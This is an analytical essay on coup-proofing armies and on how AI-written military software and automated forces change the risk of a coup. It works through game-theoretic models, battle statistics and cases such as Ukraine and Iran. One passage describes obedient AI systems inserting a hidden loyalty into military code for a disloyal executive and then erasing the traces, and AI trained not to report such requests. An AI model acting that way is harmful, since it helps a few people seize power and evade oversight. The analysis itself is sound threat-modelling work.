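Egorov and Sonin's argument for mediocre deputies applies only partly to engineers. A mediocre engineer is less able to hide a change of his own, but he also leaves more flaws for an intruder to find and is worse at noticing what a colleague has hidden. If one member of a mediocre team is brilliant and disloyal, the others are unlikely to catch him.

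Like officers who expect to lose their posts, engineers whom the ruler plans to replace are a danger until they leave, because they built the current software and still have access to it. A ruler could avoid this by keeping the skilled engineers and having loyalists review and sign their code, but loyalists who cannot understand the code would approve whatever the engineers gave them.

### When AI systems write the code

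AI systems could remove this trade-off between loyalty and skill by doing the engineers' work. Stix and colleagues noted that AI had generated more than a quarter of Google's new code by 2024. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. People still directed that work, and there is no public evidence that AI systems maintain any army's weapons without supervision.

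Replacing engineers removes possible saboteurs, as Alexander hoped to do at the NSA, but it also removes the colleagues who might notice one. Suppose each of 40 engineers has a 1% chance each year of trying to sabotage the force, and colleagues stop nine attempts in ten. The yearly chance of at least one attempt is 33%, and of at least one success about 4%. If AI systems replace all but two of the engineers, and nobody watches those two, the chance of a successful attempt is about 2%. The force is safer if the remaining two are no more likely to betray it than the others were. But one of them may be the company's chief executive, and a plotter has a strong reason to seek one of those two jobs.

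If a disloyal chief executive told human engineers to build a hidden loyalty into military software, they might refuse, resign or call a journalist. Obedient AI systems would do the work, and he could then have them search the code for traces of it.

Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse requests for help with a coup and to report them to independent outsiders. It also recommends that separate human teams control different stages of development, even when AI could do everything. Unlike human reviewers, an AI reviewer could read every change without getting tired. But if staff make 100,000 requests a day and the system wrongly reports one in 10,000, outsiders will get ten false alarms a day and may soon stop reading them. Whoever controls the training could also train the system not to report, so the human teams would have to watch that stage most closely.

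### Whistleblowers

Engineers can be a check on the people at the top because they don't need to outrank plotters to report them. If five engineers each had a 5% chance of reporting a plot, independently of one another, it would stay secret 77% of the time. If legal protection and a safe way to report raised each engineer's chance to 20%, it would stay secret only 33% of the time.

Smedley Butler, a retired US Marine general, set a precedent for reporting an alleged plot in 1934, when he told a congressional committee that a bond salesman had tried to recruit him to lead an army of veterans against President Franklin Roosevelt. The committee accepted much of his account, but nobody stood trial, and historians still disagree about how serious the plan was.

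Companies can make reporting harder. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. The company withdrew the threat after a public outcry. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of AI developers, chiefly those who work on safety, when they report catastrophic risks. It also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. A plan for a bloodless coup may not fit the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, so an engineer who reported such a plan might have to rely on other laws.

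Governments can also require engineers to report colleagues' worrying behaviour. After the submarine killings, the Pentagon drafted such a rule for everyone in the Personnel Reliability Program, under which failing to report a colleague might itself be seen as a sign of unreliability. A similar rule could make engineers afraid to speak openly to one another, as officers under surveillance are.

In a self-coup, the official who receives an engineer's report may be part of the plot. An engineer who finds that an update puts the president's orders above the law therefore needs to reach someone in parliament or a court who can read code and stop the update within days.

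Controls on insiders also hinder whistleblowers. Snowden broke the rules, and in 2020 an American appeals court held that the telephone surveillance he had exposed was illegal. A two-person rule that stops a spy from copying files also stops an honest engineer from taking out evidence of wrongdoing. Parliament could solve much of this problem by keeping its own copy of the logs and of every version of the software, so that an engineer would only have to say which entry to read.

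## What protection against coups costs in war

Reviewing every software change takes time away from fighting when an army is at war. Rulers have long faced a similar problem with soldiers, because practices that make an army less likely to stage a coup can also make it fight badly. The statistics, case studies and formal models on this trade-off all concern human armies. For machines, there is some evidence from Ukraine, where drones fly under heavy jamming, but the other claims rest on reasoning alone.

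### How coup-proofing weakens an army

A division commander who has to counterattack with tanks, artillery and aircraft needs accurate reports of where the enemy is, pilots and gunners who have practised with his tank crews, and the freedom to change his plan. A ruler who fears a coup has reason to deny him all three, because officers would need the same things to take the capital.

| What the ruler does | How it hinders a coup | What it costs in battle |
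|---|---|---|
| Promotes officers for loyalty | Commanders have less reason to rebel | Officers have little reason to learn to lead |
| Stops units training together | Officers from different units stay strangers | Tanks, artillery and aircraft fight separately |
| Makes commanders ask the capital before they move | A battalion that moves without permission gives itself away | The chance to attack passes before the answer arrives |
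| Keeps information apart in rival services | Few officers know enough to plan a coup | Units don't learn what their neighbours have seen |
| Pays for parallel forces | The army has an armed opponent | The army gets less money and fewer recruits |

Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that counterbalancing does damage by taking resources from the regular army and making it harder for the forces to coordinate. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, a review of the research, gives Libya as a standard example. Muammar Gaddafi promoted officers by ethnic and religious affiliation, rotated them often, built a large parallel security apparatus and restricted joint training. When his army fought in Chad in the 1980s, Chadian troops in pickup trucks overran its armoured bases.

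### Vietnam and the Iran–Iraq War

Poor countries often have both weak armies and frequent coups, so it is hard to tell whether coup-proofing weakens armies. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge addressed this problem in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) by comparing how states that fought in the same war promoted officers, trained troops, arranged command and handled information.

North Vietnam's army had grown out of the ruling party, whose leaders had little to fear from it. The army gave its officers responsibility and rehearsed attacks in detail. In South Vietnam, President Diem feared his generals and discouraged them from taking heavy casualties. At Ap Bac in January 1963, about 350 guerrillas held off a South Vietnamese force roughly four times as large, which had artillery, helicopters and armoured vehicles. The province chief, a political appointee, held his troops back, and the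 armoured units hesitated for hours. The guerrillas escaped that night.

South Vietnam's army had at least one good division. The 1st, stationed around Hue in the far north, trained seriously under an able general, Ngo Quang Truong, and fought well when the communists attacked the city in 1968. It had the same government, language and American suppliers as the other divisions, so its training and leadership are a likelier explanation for how well it fought than national character.

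Iraq relaxed its protections against coups during its war with Iran. Saddam Hussein had punished officers for being too competent, restricted training and used his intelligence services to watch his own forces. His army did badly for years after it invaded Iran in 1980. When Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he began to let the Republican Guard and some regular units promote able officers, rehearse large operations and act with more freedom. They retook Faw in April 1988 in under two days. They also used nerve gas, and the United States gave Iraq intelligence, so the new practices were only part of the reason they won.

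Iran's new revolutionary government distrusted the officers it had inherited from the Shah and purged thousands of them. It discovered a coup plot in July 1980, shortly before Iraq invaded. The Revolutionary Guards, which it had created as a counterweight to the regular army, often fought separately from it.

These governments responded differently to the same external danger. Talmadge explains why in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*. Many of the skills that win conventional wars make an army more dangerous at home, and even an urgent foreign threat may override a ruler's fear of his officers only slowly and partly, as in Iraq, where this took about six years of war.

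### What the battle statistics add

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, compared how much each side in a battle had done to protect itself from coups. The more the attacker had done relative to the defender, the more attackers died for each defender killed. They attribute this to weaker leadership, less initiative and poorer coordination between units.

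Narang and Talmadge's *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* examines who won whole wars. States that engaged in coup-proofing, or whose armies had a significant role inside the country, appeared substantially less likely to win, even after the researchers accounted for regime type and material strength. Their data come from thirteen questions about each state, some of which Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* lists. One is whether an intelligence service watches the regular army, which is a coup-proofing measure. Another is whether the country has ever had a coup, which indicates the risk a ruler faces but not what he has done to reduce it.

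Wealth may explain part of both results. Rich countries tend to fear coups less and have better-educated soldiers and better-maintained equipment. Tank counts and defence budgets don't fully measure those advantages, so controlling for material strength may not remove the effect of wealth.

Sudduth describes research suggesting that a ruler may accept a weaker army because defeat does him little harm at home, where coup-proofing has left his officers unable to punish him with a coup. Brown and colleagues (2015), whose work Sudduth reviews, found that coup-proofed states turned to weapons of mass destruction and alliances to make up for their weak armies. A ruler might use drones and robots for the same purpose.

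The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Avoiding the Coup-Proofing Dilemma* (2020) that some methods lower the risk of a coup without weakening the army much in battle. This is plausible for methods that change what officers want. Adolf Hitler made secret monthly payments to his field marshals, and their divisions could still train together, though the payments did not prevent the attempt on his life in July 1944. Methods that keep officers apart are harder to use without weakening the army, since units that cannot cooperate against the ruler will struggle to cooperate against anyone else.

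### Paying soldiers not to rebel

In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, an elite needs a strong army to hold down everyone else, but the army could take power for itself. The elite therefore has to pay soldiers efficiency wages, which are higher than the job would otherwise require, so that they have something to lose.

A stripped-down version shows the reasoning. Let an ordinary civilian career be worth 1. A coup succeeds with probability *p* and gives each soldier a prize *B*, and a soldier who joins a failed coup gets nothing. If a loyal career is worth *w*, he stays loyal as long as

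*w* ≥ *p* × *B*

If a coup has a 25% chance of success and a prize of 10, the ruler must pay each soldier 2.5. If better weapons raise the chance to 40%, he must pay 4. Oil or mineral income also raises the pay he must offer, because it makes holding power worth more.

A new democracy may want to cut the army that served the old rulers, so soldiers may doubt its promises. Suppose the government promises them a career worth 3, they expect to get 1 if it breaks its word, and they need 2.5 on average to stay loyal. They must then think there is at least a 75% chance that the government will keep its promise. Otherwise they do better to stage a coup while they still can. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that a foreign threat can help a new democracy survive. Soldiers have more reason to believe the promise when the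 government will need them.

### When an enemy keeps the army loyal

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that an officer who seizes power also inherits the ruler's foreign enemy. They say this is missing from the reasoning behind the dilemma, which seems to imply that rulers are in most danger from their own officers when a foreign enemy forces them to build a large army.

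The model has one ruler and one general. The ruler chooses the general and gives him resources. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever is in charge afterwards faces the outside threat. The army's strength, *S*, is the general's competence multiplied by his resources, and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability *S* / (*S* + 1), and the army defeats a threat of size *T* with probability *S* / (*S* + *T*).

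Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general and his present position is worth *v*. If the outside enemy wins, he gets 0. Attempting a coup costs him *x*, whether or not it succeeds. His expected payoffs are:

- if he stays loyal, *v* × *S* / (*S* + *T*)
- if he attempts a coup, *S* / (*S* + 1) × *S* / (*S* + *T*) − *x*

He therefore stays loyal when

*T* ≥ (*S* / *x*) × (*S* / (*S* + 1) − *v* − *x*)

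A large enough threat makes any general loyal, because he would have to pay for the coup now and might lose the prize to the enemy soon afterwards. McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with *v* at 0.25, *x* at 0.3 and a general sixteen times as competent as the ruler. Those values give the following results:

| | Threat of 1 | Threat of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best strength against the threat, allowing for what it costs | 3 | 4 |
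| Greatest strength at which the general stays loyal | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Strength the ruler provides | 2.2 | 4 |
| Chance of defeating the threat | 69% | 50% |

The ruler can give the general everything he needs to fight the larger threat, but she has to hold back some of what he needs to fight the smaller one, which lowers her chance of defeating it from 75% to 69%.

No coup happens in this version, because the ruler knows how large the threat is and adjusts the army to match. Coups happen when only the general knows the size of the threat. If the ruler prepares for a threat of 4 and the real one is 1, the general has a strength of 4 and faces little threat, so he attempts a coup with an 80% chance of success. If she prepares for a threat of 1 and the real one is 4, he stays loyal, but the army has only a 35% chance of defeating the enemy.

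The model also includes cases in which coup-proofing does not weaken the army. If the ruler raises the cost of attempting a coup from 0.3 to 0.4 and changes nothing else, the greatest safe strength against the smaller threat rises from 2.2 to 3.3, so she can provide the full 3. This supports Reiter's claim, provided that the measure leaves the troops' fighting ability unchanged.

McMahon and Slantchev argue, against Egorov and Sonin, that a ruler should not prefer mediocre deputies. In their model, competence is free but equipment is not, so a ruler who wants a weaker army does better to keep the able general and give him fewer tanks.

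The evidence on outside threats is divided. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) finds that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged wars between states. But *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth, 2020) finds that coup attempts are about 82% more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. This fits poorly with the argument of McMahon and Slantchev, who count rebels as outside threats. Their example of a threat that outlives the ruler is Mali, where soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in 2012 during a Tuareg rebellion. The same coup shows that a serious threat does not always keep soldiers loyal. Soldiers may think they are losing because of the ruler, and that removing him would improve their chances against the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev's model leaves this out, because in it the enemy is equally dangerous whoever governs.

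### Armies that can outlive the ruler

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general gets nothing if the enemy wins. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that real officers can often do better by declining to fight. He argues that dictators fear capable armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and less because they might stage a coup.

His idea adds one number to the previous example, the value *y* of the post a general could keep under the new government if he stood aside. Against a threat of 4, a loyal general with a strength of 4 has a 50% chance of winning and keeping a position worth 0.25, so he expects 0.125. He will abandon the ruler if *y* is more than 0.125, half of what he has now. The general of an able army can expect a higher *y* than the head of a feeble one, because his army is more useful to a new government.

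An exception is a movement so radical that it threatens everyone in the old regime. That pushes *y* towards 0, so even an able army will fight. Paine concludes that dictators choose competence only in narrow circumstances, whereas earlier theories expected them to do so whenever the outside threat was strong.

Egypt's generals fit the argument, since their army survived Hosni Mubarak's fall in 2011 and took power. Officers can also misjudge *y*. In February 1979 the commanders of Iran's army declared themselves neutral between the Shah's last government and the revolution, which succeeded within hours. The new authorities executed many of the Shah's generals.

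### The same models with machines

Robots earn no wage and have no ambition and no future to consider if the regime falls. This changes all three models, but most of the problem returns because people control the software.

A ruler who replaces 10,000 soldiers with robots and 40 engineers may save less on pay than expected. Machines need no efficiency wage, but the prize for taking the state stays the same size and fewer people have to share it. If each of 10,000 soldiers could win 10, the total prize is 100,000. The table shows what the ruler must pay if a plot has a 25% chance of success and its members share the prize equally.

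| Whom the ruler must keep loyal | How many a plot needs | Pay for each | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 soldiers | All 10,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| 40 engineers | All 40 | 625 | 25,000 |
| 40 engineers | Any three | 8,333 | About 333,000 |
| 40 engineers | Any one | 25,000 | 1,000,000 |

The saving disappears when all 40 engineers are needed, and buying loyalty becomes extremely expensive if any one of them could act alone. These figures overstate the pay needed, because an engineer who fails may lose his freedom as well as his salary, and a general or politician would probably take most of the prize. Even so, they show why a ruler with an automated force would rely more on approval rules and surveillance than on pay. Requiring three engineers instead of one, for example, cuts the necessary pay by two-thirds.

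Automation also removes McMahon and Slantchev's limit on the army's strength at first, because a machine gains nothing from a coup. The ruler can then build the full strength of 3 against the smaller threat. But whoever holds the signing key can gain from a coup, so the limit returns, and it may be tighter than before. If one key controls both the field army and the ruler's guards, a coup by the keyholder cannot fail. Against a threat of 4 and with a strength of 4, he expects 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from a coup and 0.125 from loyalty, so he betrays the ruler, whereas the human general would have stayed loyal. To keep the keyholder loyal, the ruler would have to cut the army's strength to about 2.7, which would lower its chance of defeating the enemy from 50% to 40%. Separate keys for the guards would restore the old limit of 4.5.

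The threat of an outside enemy also restrains a general only because he would have to live with the consequences if the enemy won, but an engineer who works for a foreign supplier can leave or sell the key to the enemy.

Automation may help the ruler get better information. Coups occur in this model because the general understands the threat better than the ruler, and a network of drones can send the same pictures to both. But this would remove the general's advantage only if the ruler could trust the pictures, because an engineer who can alter them knows more than she does, as the general did.

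In Paine's model, the engineers who run an army's robots might stand aside to save their careers, though the robots would not. A new government that captures a fleet of armed drones needs people who can run it, and training replacements could take years. The engineers therefore have a high *y* under almost any successor, and little reason to defend a failing ruler unless the rebels threaten to kill them too.

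### Central control without weak officers

Automation removes some of the ways coup-proofing has weakened armies in war. Two robot battalions can train together without their commanders becoming friends who might plot together. A president can track a brigade's position minute by minute, so he has less need to forbid it to move. He can also choose engineers for ability rather than loyalty and rely on locks and records to prevent a coup.

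The locks slow the force down. If an enemy vehicle stays in one place for ten minutes on average and may leave at any moment, the chance that it is still there after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/10), where e is about 2.718.

| What must happen before a strike | Time | Chance the target is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Find the target and send a drone | 3 minutes | 74% |
| The same, with one officer's approval | 5 minutes | 61% |
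| The same, with three approvals one after another | 9 minutes | 41% |
| The same, with approval from the capital | 23 minutes | 10% |

The times are invented, but an army that needs the capital's approval for every strike would lose most of its targets. Approving whole operations in advance avoids the delay, but a unit with a week's permission could misuse it without anyone's help.

Buying from several suppliers protects against a disloyal company, but it recreates the division between rival services. A drone from one supplier may not be able to pass a target to another supplier's gun unless someone builds a connection between them. Linking every pair takes three connections with three suppliers and ten with five. Ukraine's forces partly solve this with Delta, a shared digital map to which many kinds of unit and drone contribute. A shared map makes the army quicker, but an intruder who gets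 into it can mislead everyone at once.

Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI makes good data and human judgement more valuable. If he is right, coup-proofed armies may gain less from AI than other armies do. If a ruler forbids his army, guards and police to share information, each will have less data to train its systems on, and nobody will see all of the information. Lindsay does not discuss coups, so this extends his reasoning, but it fits Talmadge's finding that blocking information made armies fight badly.

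David Parnas pointed out that missile defence software has to make assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and the enemy can change those weapons on the day of battle. Human units adapt when a junior officer notices the change and acts on it. A force in which only the capital may alter the software would have to wait for an update, and every safeguard on updates would make the wait longer.

### Jamming and the need to delegate

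The war in Ukraine has shown how fragile central control becomes when an enemy attacks the communication links. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian jamming. Both sides have turned to targeting software that lets a drone finish its attack alone, and to drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming cannot affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until impact, but the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

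A cable helps protect a ruler against a coup because a person stays in command of every strike and can refuse or stop it. Once an autonomous drone loses its link, no one can refuse or stop its strikes. Most long-range attacks are beyond the reach of a cable, so there the choice is between autonomy and a radio link that the enemy may cut.

Iran is evidence that fear of coups does not always lead to tight central control. Its government keeps the Revolutionary Guards as a counterweight to the regular army. Yet in 2008 the Guards reorganised themselves into provincial commands that could fight on alone if an enemy destroyed the headquarters in Tehran. On 13 June 2025 Israel killed the chief of Iran's general staff, the commander of the Guards and the head of their missile force. Iran still fired missiles at Israel that evening and continued until a ceasefire eleven days later, and no coup attempt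 became public.

The war also exposed great weaknesses. Israeli aircraft flew over Tehran with little opposition, and Israeli agents launched drones from inside Iran. It is hard to say how much coup-proofing contributed to this, since Israel's aircraft and intelligence would have given it a large advantage over most armies. The Guards' willingness to fight without orders fits Paine's exception better than it fits the picture of a timid, coup-proofed force. Their commanders could expect very little from a government that replaced the Islamic Republic, so the regime could trust them to act independently.

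Machines don't need a shared fate to keep fighting, so rulers can delegate even when their officers are less committed. The risk is that a unit built to act alone may turn on the ruler. The Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, gained heavy weapons and considerable freedom to act in Ukraine. In June 2023, when the defence ministry was trying to bring Wagner's fighters under contract, they seized a military headquarters in Rostov and drove towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft before their leader called them back.

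A ruler could limit that risk with robots that stop if they move towards the capital without fresh approval. The restriction would not hinder the army at the border, but it would weaken the army's defence at home if an enemy broke through. If the enemy then approached the capital, the ruler would have to remove the restriction just when his officers had the most reason to doubt that he would survive.
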